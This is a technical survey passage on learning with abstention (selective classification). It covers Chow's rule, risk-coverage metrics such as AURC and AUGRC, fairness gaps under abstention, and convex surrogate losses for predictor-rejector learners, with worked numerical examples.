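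Easwaran takes beliefs as basic and probabilities as a convenient summary of them, while Dorst argues that belief is just sufficient confidence. Dorst also treats suspending judgment as not believing either way, though some philosophers regard it as a separate attitude. He replies that neither this attitude nor the mere lack of belief can be more accurate when the proposition is true than when it is false, so each would have a fixed score. If the scores differed, one state would always be better than the other.

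### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is a serious problem for any threshold below 1. *Levi and the Lottery* (Olsson, 2006) presents it with a million tickets, exactly one of which wins. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, so by the threshold rule one should believe of every ticket that it will lose. But one also knows that some ticket will win, so these beliefs cannot all be true.

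Easwaran accepts the inconsistency and argues that it is harmless. Someone who believes of each ticket in a three-ticket lottery that it will lose has exactly two true beliefs, whichever ticket wins, and so is certain to score 2R − W. If W is less than 2R, this is better than suspending judgment on all three. Removing the inconsistency would mean giving up beliefs that are worth having on average. Similarly, a candidate who is 99% sure of each of 100 answers should not leave blanks merely because at least one answer is probably wrong.

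Levi's theory avoids the contradiction by making belief relative to a question. If the inquirer asks which ticket will win, every answer has a probability of 1/n, which is never below b/n, so she rejects none and suspends judgment. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will lose, she may believe that it will. Olsson defends Levi's further requirement that she settle such questions one at a time, updating her probabilities after each. With a threshold of 0.99, she can exclude tickets until 99 remain. The next one has a 98/99 chance of losing, just under 0.99, so she has to stop.

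This keeps her beliefs consistent, but the tickets she excludes depend on the order in which she considers them, even though all had the same chance. Dorst rejects that kind of dependence, comparing it to an exam on which renumbering the questions changes the rational answers. Olsson objects in turn that if belief is only a label for high confidence, it is unclear what anyone gains by applying the label.

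Much of the dispute is about what beliefs are for. Adding up the scores is reasonable if each answer stands alone, as it does on most exams, but much less reasonable if someone then uses the answers together as premises. A hundred independent answers that are each 99% likely to be right have only about a 37% chance of all being right. Dorst replies that premises require certainty, which is a stronger state than belief.

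## The trade-off between errors and abstentions

A bank that cannot set a penalty λ may still know that at most 1% of the machine's readings should be wrong, or that its clerks can handle 20% of the digits. Franc and colleagues compare three ways to state the task of an abstaining learner, assuming that it knows the distribution P:

- minimize the expected cost, where an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c
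- maximize coverage while keeping selective risk at or below a cap ρ
- minimize selective risk while keeping coverage at or above a required level

Chow solved the first problem. Pietraszek introduced the second in 2005, and Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the third. They prove that the general version of Chow's rule solves all three, although the cut-off is set differently for each. The learner gives its best answer to input x if the conditional risk r(x), the expected loss of that answer, is below the cut-off, and abstains if it is above. If the two are equal, the learner may have to decide by tossing a biased coin.

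### Why one rule solves all three problems

The proof takes any selective classifier (f, g) and replaces its answer to each input with the best one, leaving g unchanged. Coverage stays the same because it depends only on g. The expected loss on each input stays the same or falls, so selective risk cannot rise. The learner can therefore always use the best answers and only has to decide which inputs to answer.

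For the second problem, multiplying the cap on selective risk by the coverage turns it into

E[g(X)(r(X) − ρ)] ≤ 0

An answer with a conditional risk below ρ creates slack, and one above ρ uses it up. To answer as many inputs as possible, the learner should take them in order of increasing risk and stop when the slack runs out. If it skipped one input and answered a riskier one, swapping them would free up slack for more answers. In the third problem, the learner follows the same order and stops at the required coverage. In the cost problem, it stops when r(x) reaches c.

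Suppose half of all digits are clean, and the machine misreads 2% of them. Another 30% are worn, with an error rate of 10%, and the remaining 20% are smudged, with an error rate of 40%. The bank caps selective risk at 4%. Answering all the clean digits creates slack of 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.01, while answering all the worn ones would use 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.018. The machine should therefore answer 0.01/0.018, or five ninths, of the worn digits, chosen at random, which brings coverage to two thirds. Without random choice, it would have to choose between 50% coverage and 80% coverage, and 80% coverage would break the cap with a selective risk of 5%.

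A bank that required a coverage of two thirds would get the same machine. A bank with an abstention cost of 0.10 could also get it, although at that cost it wouldn't matter what share of the worn digits the machine answered. Ties like this are common when inputs fall into a few types. If the conditional risk varies continuously, ties have probability zero and the machine doesn't need the coin.

The cut-off in this example is 10%, even though the cap is 4%, because the cap limits the average risk across all the answers given, while the cut-off limits the risk of any single answer. A bank that applied the 4% cap to each answer, and so answered only when at least 96% sure, would reduce its coverage from two thirds to one half.

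The same reasoning applies to a classifier that doesn't give the best answers, as long as r(x) is the risk of the answers it gives. The learner also doesn't need to know r(x) exactly. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score proper if it is always lower for an input with lower conditional risk. Such a score ranks the inputs correctly, so a learner can be badly overconfident and still achieve the best selective risk at every coverage, though it would have to use data to find a different cut-off.

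### Chow's relation between the two rates

Let u = 1 − t be the largest error probability that the learner tolerates in an answer. Let A(u) be its abstention rate and E(u) its error rate over all inputs, including those on which it abstains. If the learner lowers u slightly, the only answers it withdraws are those with an error probability just below the old u. About a fraction u of them would have been wrong, so 100 extra abstentions prevent about 100u errors. In symbols,

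dE = −u dA

The error rate is zero at u = 0, since the learner then gives only answers that are certain to be right. Adding up the small changes from there gives

E(u) = −∫₀^u v dA(v)

The formula has a minus sign because the abstention rate falls as the tolerance rises. Chow notes in the abstract of *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* that the formula gives the error rate from the abstention rates alone.

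Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, use Chow's relation to study the identification of quantum states. They also give the equivalent formula for the expected cost when an abstention costs u:

E(u) + u·A(u) = ∫₀^u A(v) dv

In one example, a device has to tell apart two states that no measurement can separate perfectly, and the loss for abstaining is 0.3. The best strategy is to abstain 72.4% of the time, which gives an error rate of 4.3% and an expected loss of 0.26.

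Abstaining has diminishing returns. The slope of the error rate plotted against the abstention rate is −u, and u falls as the learner abstains more. Preventing one more error takes about two more abstentions when u is near 0.5 and about 20 when u is 0.05.

Counting abstentions doesn't require labels, so a bank could in principle estimate its machine's error rate from unlabeled checks by varying the threshold and recording how often the machine abstains. This works only if the machine's probabilities are right. The overconfident learner that assigns each of its answers an 80% probability of being right, but is right 60% of the time, abstains on everything when u is below 0.2 and on nothing when u is above it. When it answers everything, Chow's formula gives an error rate of 20%, but the true rate is 40%.

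Hellman and Raviv give an upper limit on the abstention rate. Every input on which the learner abstains has an error probability above 1 − t. If E₀ is the error rate without abstention, then

A ≤ E₀/(1 − t)

A machine that would misread 2% of digits if it answered all of them will therefore abstain on at most 20% at t = 0.9. Hellman and Raviv use this limit to show that, with two classes and a fixed threshold, the abstention rate falls exponentially as the learner gets more independent observations of each item.

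### A worked example

Suppose there are two labels, and the probability that an input is positive is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability of the better answer is then uniform on [0.5, 1]. A learner with tolerance u abstains when this probability is between 0.5 and 1 − u, which happens for a fraction

A(u) = (0.5 − u)/0.5 = 1 − 2u

of inputs. By Chow's relation, the overall error rate is

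E(u) = ∫₀^u 2v dv = u²

Coverage is 2u, so the selective risk is u²/(2u) = u/2.

| Threshold t | Tolerance u | Abstention rate | Overall error rate | Selective risk | Average score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

At a penalty of 3, the right threshold is 0.75. The learner then gets 43.75% of all inputs right and 6.25% wrong, for a score of 0.4375 − 3 × 0.0625 = 0.25. If it answers everything, the penalties for its errors cancel out its correct answers and it scores 0. A threshold of 0.9 is too cautious. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 50 abstentions per 100 inputs and prevents almost 19 errors. Raising it again to 0.9 adds 30 more abstentions but prevents only about five more errors.

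The threshold of 0.75 also gives the highest coverage under a 12.5% cap on selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at 50% coverage.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

For a known distribution, the best attainable risk-coverage curve shows the lowest possible selective risk at each coverage. The curve never falls as coverage increases, because each additional input is at least as risky as those already answered. In the example above, the curve is a straight line, with selective risk equal to a quarter of the coverage. A learner with less accurate probabilities may have a higher selective risk at a given coverage, but no learner that sees the same inputs can have a lower one on average.

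Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it, known as AURC. To compute it from n test questions, they sort the answers from most to least confident and calculate

AURC = (1/n) Σᵢ (number of errors among the first i answers)/i

where i runs from 1 to n. Franc and colleagues interpret this as the selective risk to expect if somebody picks the required coverage at random, with every level equally likely. In the example it is 0.125. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random abstention as a baseline, which gives a flat curve at the overall error rate and so an area of 0.25 here.

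At the other extreme, a learner could rank every wrong answer below every right one. A learner that did this with an overall error rate e would have an area of e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), or about 0.034 in the example. Some papers subtract this ideal value and report the "excess" area. But even a learner that knows P exactly has an excess area of 0.09 in the example, because the labels are partly random and nobody could predict which answers will be wrong. So a large excess doesn't prove that the learner's confidence scores could be better.

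The area gives a lot of weight to confident errors. An error in position j of the ranking counts in every average from the j-th onward, so it adds

(1/n)(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the area. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. With 20 answers, an error in the most confident one adds 0.18, which is 72 times as much as an error in the least confident one.

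Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that a system can therefore get worse while its area improves. Suppose two learners each give ten answers. The first gets its most and least confident answers wrong, and the second gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers wrong. The second learner makes more errors and is slightly worse at ranking its answers. A randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 43% of the time for the second learner, against 50% for the first. Yet the second learner's AURC is 0.26, better than the first's 0.30.

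In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs, Traub and colleagues found a real case where AURC favored the system that was less accurate and ranked its answers less well. The better system made 446 errors, but four very confident ones raised its curve sharply at low coverage. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

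Their remedy, AUGRC, replaces selective risk with the overall error rate, so the denominator is always n instead of i. An error's weight then falls steadily with its position, and the two learners above get 0.11 and 0.18, which ranks them correctly. Franc and colleagues had already used the same average as a training objective for confidence scores, because calculating it doesn't require sorting the answers. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

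Which area is better depends partly on who will use it. A patient who has received a diagnosis wants to know how often such diagnoses are wrong, which is the selective risk. A hospital that wants to limit undetected errors among all its patients needs the overall error rate. AURC is reasonable if the goal is a low risk per answer across a wide range of coverages, but on small or badly labeled test sets a few examples can determine the result.

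AUGRC also has a simple formula in terms of accuracy a and the probability q that a right answer has more confidence than a wrong one:

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − q) + (1 − a)²/2

The probability q is better known as the AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that two confidence scores attached to the same predictor have the same a, so AUGRC must rank them exactly as q does. When comparing such scores, reporting both AUGRC and AUROC therefore gives no more evidence than reporting one of them.

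A single area also doesn't show where the curves cross. In an experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a method had a good area because it did well at coverages of 50–70%, but was worse than its competitor at 80%. A hospital planning to use 80% coverage should compare the methods at that coverage. The area also depends on the range of coverages included. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result that reported areas but not the coverages they included. For 300 problems with 63% accuracy, a perfect ranking has an area of about 0.01 if the average stops at 73.7% coverage, and about 0.08 over the full curve.

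The usual area under the risk-coverage curve also counts all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one makes its serious errors with more confidence than the other. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) calls for measures that allow other losses, for example when some classes are rare.

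### When the probabilities are wrong

A threshold on the estimated probability of the best answer gives the best trade-off only if the estimates rank the inputs correctly. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class and report better results on satellite and aerial images from several sensors.

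Suppose a machine assigns 90% confidence to its answer whenever it answers "4," but is right only 80% of the time. When it answers "9," it assigns 80% confidence but is right 90% of the time. With a single threshold of 85%, it gives the 4s and withholds the 9s, although the 9s are more reliable. Raising the threshold for 4s above 90% and lowering the one for 9s to 80% corrects this. If the machine were overconfident in the same way for both digits, adjusting the single threshold would be enough. Separate thresholds don't help if the machine's confidence ranks answers wrongly within a class, for instance because it is overconfident about smudged 4s but not about clean ones.

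### Balanced error and worst-group error

Even with perfect probabilities, no single threshold is optimal for every goal. The overall error rate can be low even when the error rate on a rare group of inputs is high. Researchers therefore often use the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the groups, or the worst-group error, which is the highest of them. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* that Chow's rule can be far from optimal for these measures.

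Suppose 900 digits are in a common typeface and 100 in a rare one. The machine misreads half of the 100 worn digits in the common typeface, 40% of the 50 worn digits in the rare one, and no others. The clerk has time for 50 digits. Chow's rule sends 50 worn digits in the common typeface, since they are the riskiest. That leaves 25 errors among 850 answers in the common typeface, or 2.9%, and 20 among 100 in the rare one, or 20%. These rates average to a balanced error of 11.5%. If the clerk gets the 50 worn digits in the rare typeface instead, the machine makes five more errors overall, but the balanced error falls to 2.8%.

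An abstention changes the balanced error in two ways, by preventing a possible error and by reducing the number of answers in its group. The value of abstaining on one input therefore depends on how often the learner abstains on the rest of the group. Narasimhan and colleagues define the groups by the true label, which the learner doesn't know, so it also has to consider every possible label. If p_y is the posterior probability of label y, the optimal rule is to abstain when

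max_y (p_y/α_y) < Σ_y (1/α_y − μ_y) p_y − c

Here α_y is proportional to the share of all inputs that belong to y's group and receive an answer, and μ_y is an adjustment for that group. Dividing by α_y gives more weight to groups with few answers. The right side varies between inputs, so no fixed threshold on the top probability can reproduce the rule. For the worst-group error, the optimal solution may be a random mixture of such rules.

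Narasimhan and colleagues show that training the classifier to minimize balanced error and then applying Chow's rule isn't optimal either. This approach weights groups by how common they are in the data, when the weights should depend on how many of each group's inputs the learner answers. Their method keeps the trained classifier unchanged and searches for good values of α and μ. With two groups, it has only one parameter to tune. On ImageNet-LT, a collection of photographs in which many classes have few examples, Chow's rule did much better on common classes than on those with at most 20 training images. Their method lowered the balanced error and narrowed this gap.

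However, the balanced error does not measure which inputs get an answer. In the typeface example, it fell because the machine stopped answering half of the digits in the rare typeface.

### Separate caps for each class

A doctor may want to miss at most 1% of ill patients and wrongly diagnose at most 9% of healthy ones, while referring as few people as possible. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) study this problem for two classes in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*. The learner chooses one region for patients who could be healthy and one for patients who could be ill. Each region must include enough of its own class to meet that class's error limit, and the learner abstains where the regions overlap.

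In the worked example, suppose the positive label means that the patient is ill, so the probability of illness, x, is uniform between 0 and 1. If the doctor sends home everyone with x below a, she misses a fraction a² of ill patients, and the 1% cap gives a = 0.1. If she diagnoses the illness whenever x is above b, she misdiagnoses a fraction (1 − b)² of healthy patients, and the 9% cap gives b = 0.7. She then refers the 60% of patients with x between 0.1 and 0.7. With one threshold for both answers, she would need t = 0.9 to meet the stricter cap, and would refer 80%.

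The error rate also depends on its denominator. Kalan and colleagues count errors as a share of all members of a class, including those on whom the learner abstains. Hanczar and Dougherty, who studied a similar problem in 2008, count them as a share of only those the learner classifies. If a doctor refers 40 of 100 ill patients and misses the illness in three of the other 60, the error rate is 3% by the first definition and 5% by the second.

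Kalan and colleagues prove that a learner with only n labeled examples and a hypothesis class of VC dimension d can keep its abstention rate within roughly √(d/n) of the best possible, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner therefore needs about four times as many examples to halve its excess abstention. No method can improve on this rate in general. The proof of this limit uses pairs of inputs that differ only slightly in how strongly they favor each class. A learner with too few examples can't tell which member of a pair belongs in which region, and its mistakes force the regions to overlap.

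This guarantee allows each class's error rate to exceed its cap by a small margin, which shrinks as the learner sees more examples of that class, so it is widest for rare classes. The margin is hard to avoid. Kalan and colleagues construct a case in which a learner could meet both caps exactly without ever abstaining, but would have to abstain on everything to get both error rates strictly below the caps.

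Randomization can remove the margin. Suppose the cap is 5% and the learned region's error rate may be as high as 6%. The learner uses this region with probability 5/6, and otherwise uses a region that includes every input and so never misses a member of the class. Its error rate, averaged over the random choice, is at most 5/6 × 6% = 5%. But if the learner makes the random choice once and keeps the result, its error rate may still be 6%.

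### Gaps between groups of people

Jones and co-authors reported in 2021 that abstention can make a classifier more accurate overall while harming some demographic groups. Narasimhan and colleagues describe the setting as one where misleading cues define the groups and Chow's rule favors the majority. The following made-up numbers show how this can happen when a system abstains at confidence below 0.8.

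| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors without abstention | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 120 (12%) |
| Answers with abstention | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Errors among these answers | 20 (2.8%) | 20 (50%) | 40 (5.3%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the error rate among answers for the minority rises from 30% to 50%. A cue that works for most people may mislead the system about the minority, so it is most confident when it is wrong. Coverage is also lower for the minority, at 40% compared with 80% for the majority.

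If the system used the true probabilities given all the inputs, including group membership, raising the threshold could not increase the error rate among any group's answers, because the system would withdraw each group's riskiest answers first. Error rates could still differ between groups, and the gap could widen because the rate might fall faster in one group than in another.

Jones and co-authors suggested training the underlying classifier to do well on its worst group before applying the threshold. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes several later remedies. Lee and co-authors changed the training loss to enforce a condition called sufficiency, which roughly means that a given score should be equally reliable in every group. The system in the table violates it, because its answers are right 97% of the time for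 the majority and 50% for the minority. Shah and co-authors extended the approach to predicting numbers, and Schreuder and Chzhen analyzed how to minimize selective risk at a required coverage under a fairness constraint.

Lenders and colleagues propose a system that also abstains when a prediction looks unfair. It first searches for groups that the classifier may treat differently. In their illustration, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and for 40% of other people with the same degree. If a person belongs to such a group, the system compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favored reference group, such as white men. It passes confident but apparently unfair predictions to a human reviewer, with the reasons for flagging them. It reverses apparently unfair predictions that have low confidence, on the assumption that they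 are probably wrong.

Lenders and colleagues report smaller gaps in the rates of errors and favorable decisions among people who receive a prediction. Outcomes for everyone else depend on the reviewers. The reversals are harder to justify by the reasoning behind Chow's rule, because with two labels, reversing a prediction that is more than 50% likely to be right increases the chance of an error.

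## Learning to abstain from noisy data

Chow's rule needs the posterior probability of the best answer, which a learner with only a sample doesn't know. When the labels are noisy, eliminating the rules that don't fit the sample may leave none, so the learner has to approximate Chow's rule statistically.

Most of the theory concerns two labels and uses Chow's scale, on which abstaining has a loss of c = 1 − t. Let η(x) be the probability that input x is positive. When t is above 1/2, Chow's rule abstains if η(x) is between 1 − t and t.

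### Estimating the probability first

A plug-in rule estimates η from the labeled sample and then applies Chow's rule as if the estimate were exact. The estimate can come from logistic regression, for example, or from the share of positives among similar inputs. The estimate doesn't depend on the penalty, so the learner can change t without retraining.

Herbei and Wegkamp analyzed these rules in 2006. The excess loss of a rule is its average loss minus that of Chow's rule with the true probabilities. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) explain in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* that this excess depends on how accurate the estimate is and how often η(x) is close to one of the two cut-offs.

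Suppose the estimate is never off by more than some small ε. The learner can then make a wrong decision only if η(x) is within ε of t or of 1 − t. A wrong decision adds exactly the distance between η(x) and the cut-off to the expected loss, which is at most ε. The excess loss is therefore at most ε times the probability that an input is this close to a cut-off. If that probability is at most a constant times ε^α, then

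excess loss ≤ constant × ε^(1+α)

The assumption about the probability is a margin condition, and a larger α means that fewer cases fall near the threshold. In the worked example, where η is uniform between 0 and 1, α is 1 and the excess loss is at most 2ε². At t = 0.75, Chow's rule has an average loss of 0.1875. An estimate of η that is off by up to 0.1 adds at most 0.02 to this, and an error of up to 0.05 adds at most 0.005.

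If most inputs are right beside a cut-off, α is 0 and the excess loss can be as large as ε. If no input is within 0.1 of a cut-off, the learner makes every decision correctly once ε is below 0.1.

The main weakness of plug-in rules is that estimating a probability can be much harder than deciding whether it is above or below a cut-off. If the learner assumes only that η changes gradually with D numerical features, the error of the best estimates falls roughly as n^(−1/(2+D)) with n examples. With ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. Logistic regression needs far less data, but it assumes a particular formula for η. If the formula is wrong, some estimates may stay on the wrong side of a cut-off no matter how much data the learner has.

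### Replacing the abstention loss

A learner can also skip estimating the probabilities and try to search a class of functions for the one with the lowest average abstention loss on the sample. Each function f gives an input a score. The learner answers "positive" if the score is above a cut-off δ, "negative" if it is below −δ, and abstains otherwise.

This loss is hard to minimize because it can only be 0, c or 1. A small change in f usually leaves it the same, so the search has no slope to follow. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, note that minimizing it directly is typically NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Learners therefore use a surrogate, a loss that is easier to minimize and should lead to the same decisions.

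Bartlett and Wegkamp proposed a bent version of the hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines. Let y be +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, and let z = y·f(x), which is above zero when the score has the right sign. Their loss is

- φ(z) = 1 − λz if z < 0
- φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
- φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

The slope for wrong answers is (1 − c)/c, which is the penalty λ. When λ = 1, the bend at zero disappears and the formula gives the ordinary hinge loss. The bent loss is convex, so a downhill search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

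To see why this loss works, take an input with probability η and a score s between 0 and 1. The expected loss is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + λs) = 1 − s·[(1 + λ)η − λ]

The expression in square brackets is the expected score for answering "positive" on the penalty scale. It is above zero exactly when η is above t, and the best s is then 1. Otherwise no positive s is better than 0. Raising s beyond 1 never helps, because the loss on positives is already 0 and the loss on negatives keeps growing. The same argument for negative scores gives −1 when η is below 1 − t. The best function is therefore 1 where Chow's rule is to answer "positive," 0 where it is to abstain, and −1 where it is to answer "negative."

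A surrogate with this property is consistent, meaning that the function that minimizes its expected value makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. Consistency assumes that the learner knows the distribution and can choose any function, so it gives no guarantee for a learner with a limited sample. Bartlett and Wegkamp therefore also prove that, with δ = 1/2, the excess abstention loss is at most 2c times the excess surrogate loss. At t = 0.75, a learner within 0.02 of the lowest possible surrogate loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible abstention loss.

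Yuan and Wegkamp found the exact condition for other convex surrogates. A surrogate φ is consistent with cut-off δ if and only if it has a slope at both δ and −δ, the slope at δ is negative, and

φ′(δ)/(φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)) = c

For the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), the right cut-off is ln λ, or about 1.1 at a penalty of 3. For the squared loss, (1 − z)², it is 2t − 1. For the ordinary hinge loss, the best score is 1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99, so no cut-off can identify which answers to withhold.

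With the logistic loss, a new penalty requires only a new cut-off, whereas the bent hinge loss contains λ and so requires retraining. But the logistic loss has a weaker guarantee, because it estimates probabilities everywhere when only the cut-offs matter. The excess abstention loss is at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss, so reducing the latter a hundredfold improves the guarantee only tenfold. The same reduction in the excess bent hinge loss improves its guarantee a hundredfold. As a compromise, Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, derived a double hinge loss that concentrates on estimating the probabilities near the two cut-offs.

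How fast a learner improves with the bent hinge loss again depends on how many inputs are near the cut-offs. If the learner chooses from a finite set of functions, Bartlett and Wegkamp's bound on the excess includes a term for the limited sample, which falls as n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), where α is the exponent in the margin condition. This rate is 1/√n when α is 0, n^(−2/3) when α is 1, and close to 1/n when α is very large. The bound also includes a term for how far the best function in the set is from Chow's rule, which more data can't reduce.

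### A separate function for abstaining

Bartlett and Wegkamp's learner uses one function both to choose the answer and to decide whether to give it. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue in *Learning with Rejection* that this can be too restrictive, and give an example in which the inputs lie on a line.

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 10. The labels are coin tosses below 3, all negative between 3 and 6, and all positive above 6. The learner's scores have the form x − θ. The most accurate choice is θ = 6, which gives an error rate of 15%, all from inputs below 3.

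The learner should abstain on those inputs, but they are farthest below 6, so their scores have large absolute values, which are treated as a sign of confidence. With a cut-off on the absolute score, the learner abstains first on inputs near 6, where it is always right. It would abstain on every input below 3 only if the cut-off were 6, and then it would abstain on everything. At c = 0.25, no combination of θ and a cut-off has an average loss below 0.15, and the learner can get 0.15 by never abstaining. With a second function, r(x) = x − 3, the learner can abstain whenever r(x) is zero or below, which halves the loss to 0.075.

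This is consistent with Chow's rule. A threshold on the true posterior probability would also make the learner abstain below 3, but x − 6 isn't a function of that probability. The argument for a second function is therefore strongest when the predictor comes from a simple class, since a predictor flexible enough to estimate the posterior well wouldn't need one.

Cortes and co-authors learn the predictor h and the rejector r together. One of their convex surrogates for the abstention loss is

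max(1 + (r(x) − y·h(x))/2, c·(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0)

The first term is large when the learner confidently gives a wrong answer, and the second is large when it abstains. They prove that this surrogate is consistent and that the excess abstention loss is at most 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) times the excess surrogate loss. This factor is about 2.7 at t = 0.75 and grows without limit as t approaches 1/2.

Learning a second function also loosens the bound on the gap between the loss on the sample and the loss on new inputs. The bound adds the complexity of the class of rejectors to that of the class of predictors. For typical classes, both complexities fall as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so the rate stays the same but the constant is larger. In the paper's experiments, learning two functions often gave a notable improvement over the best existing confidence-based methods.

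### More than two labels

A natural extension to more labels keeps the rejector and replaces the predictor's loss with a multiclass loss. Ni and co-authors tried this in 2019, found it difficult, and left open whether any surrogate of this predictor-rejector kind is consistent. Mao and colleagues showed that some are, but that many obvious choices are not.

One version of their surrogate is

ℓ(h, x, y)·e^(r(x)) + c·e^(−r(x))

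where ℓ is an ordinary loss for the predictor. Let A be the lowest expected value of ℓ that a predictor can achieve on an input. The best r is then ½ ln(c/A), so the learner answers when A is below c. Chow's rule answers when 1 minus the highest posterior probability is below c. For the two to agree, A has to depend only on that highest probability.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training neural networks, doesn't meet this condition when there are three or more labels. If three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the lowest expected cross-entropy is about 0.95. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, it is about 0.69. Under Chow's rule with t = 0.55, a learner answers on the first input and abstains on the second. A learner that abstains when cross-entropy is above a fixed cut-off can't do the same, because the second input has the lower value. The problem doesn't arise with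 only two labels, since the higher probability determines the lower one.

Mao and colleagues prove that three other losses do work. The simplest is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. Its lowest expected value is 1 minus the highest posterior probability. Their proof settled Ni and co-authors' question, but all three losses are awkward in practice. The mean absolute error is hard to optimize, another isn't convex, and the third imposes a constraint that doesn't fit the usual output layer of a neural network.

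Their two-stage method is easier to use. The learner first trains a predictor with cross-entropy or another standard loss and then leaves it unchanged. In the second stage, it trains only the rejector, with the loss

1[the predictor is wrong]·e^(r(x)) + c·e^(−r(x))

where the bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The best rejector answers exactly when this predictor's probability of error is below c. An organization can therefore add a rejector to a large model without the expense of retraining it. However, the predictor may have sacrificed accuracy on easy inputs to do better on hard ones that the rejector later withholds.

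Consistency alone guarantees little when the learner is limited to a simple class of functions, because it assumes that the learner can choose any function. In 2023, Mozannar and co-authors therefore sought a surrogate that is also realizable-consistent, meaning that if some predictor and rejector in the available classes have zero loss, minimizing the surrogate within those classes leads to zero loss too. Mao and colleagues prove that their own losses have both properties if multiplying a function in one of the classes by a constant always gives another function in that class, as it does for linear functions.

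They also compare their approach with treating "I don't know" as one more label with its own score. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a disk. On one side of a line the labels are coin tosses, and on the other side a second line separates the labels perfectly. A linear predictor and a linear rejector solve this exactly. If abstention is instead a third label with a linear score, the learner abstains where that score exceeds both of the others. The boundary of this region generally has a corner, so it can't match the straight line around the noisy inputs without a more complicated score. On three standard image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the two-stage method consistently had a lower abstention loss than the best methods that use an extra label.

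*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends these results to learners that can pass an input to one of several experts. Abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case of a single expert. The penalty for using each expert can depend on the input and its true label, so a bank could include the chance that a given clerk misreads a given smudge. Similar guarantees hold when the answer is a number instead of a label.

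### Why abstaining can speed up learning

Without assumptions about the noise, a learner that must always answer can generally use n labels to get its error rate only to within about √(d/n) of the best rule in a class of VC dimension d. To see why, suppose a single input is positive with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The share of positives among n labels typically differs from the true probability by about 1/(2√n), so the learner needs roughly 1/ε² labels to tell the two cases apart.

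Now suppose that abstaining has a loss of 0.49, slightly less than the average loss from guessing by coin toss. If ε is below 0.01, the best answer has an expected loss above 0.49, so the learner does better by abstaining and needs no labels. If ε is larger, about 10,000 labels are enough to identify the better answer fairly reliably. That number doesn't grow as the learner aims for greater accuracy.

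Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, turn this idea into a general method. Take two rules that seem about equally good and disagree on a share q of inputs. With two labels, exactly one of the rules is right on each of those inputs, so they have an average error rate of 1/2 there. The mid-point rule gives their common answer where they agree and abstains where they disagree. Its average loss is

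(average error rate of the two rules) − q(t − 1/2)

If the rules have error rates of 30% and 30.2% and disagree on 20% of inputs, the mid-point rule has a loss of 29.9% at t = 0.51 and 25.1% at t = 0.75. Both losses are lower than either rule's error rate, and the learner doesn't have to find out which rule is better.

If the rules rarely disagree, abstaining gains little, but the choice between them is also easier to make well. Their error rates can differ only because of the inputs on which they disagree, so the sample measures the difference to within about √(q/n). The learner's excess loss is then roughly

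√(q/n) − q(t − 1/2)

For the least favorable q, this equals 1/(4n(t − 1/2)). The excess therefore falls as 1/n whether the rules disagree often or rarely. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy prove that for a class of VC dimension d it is, with high probability and up to a constant factor, at most

d·ln(n/d)/(n(t − 1/2))

The learner uses half of the sample to find the rule with the fewest errors and all rules that do nearly as well. It then forms the mid-point between the best rule and each of the others, and uses the other half of the sample to choose the mid-point with the lowest abstention loss. If the best rule is clearly better than the rest, the learner can pair it with itself and never abstain.

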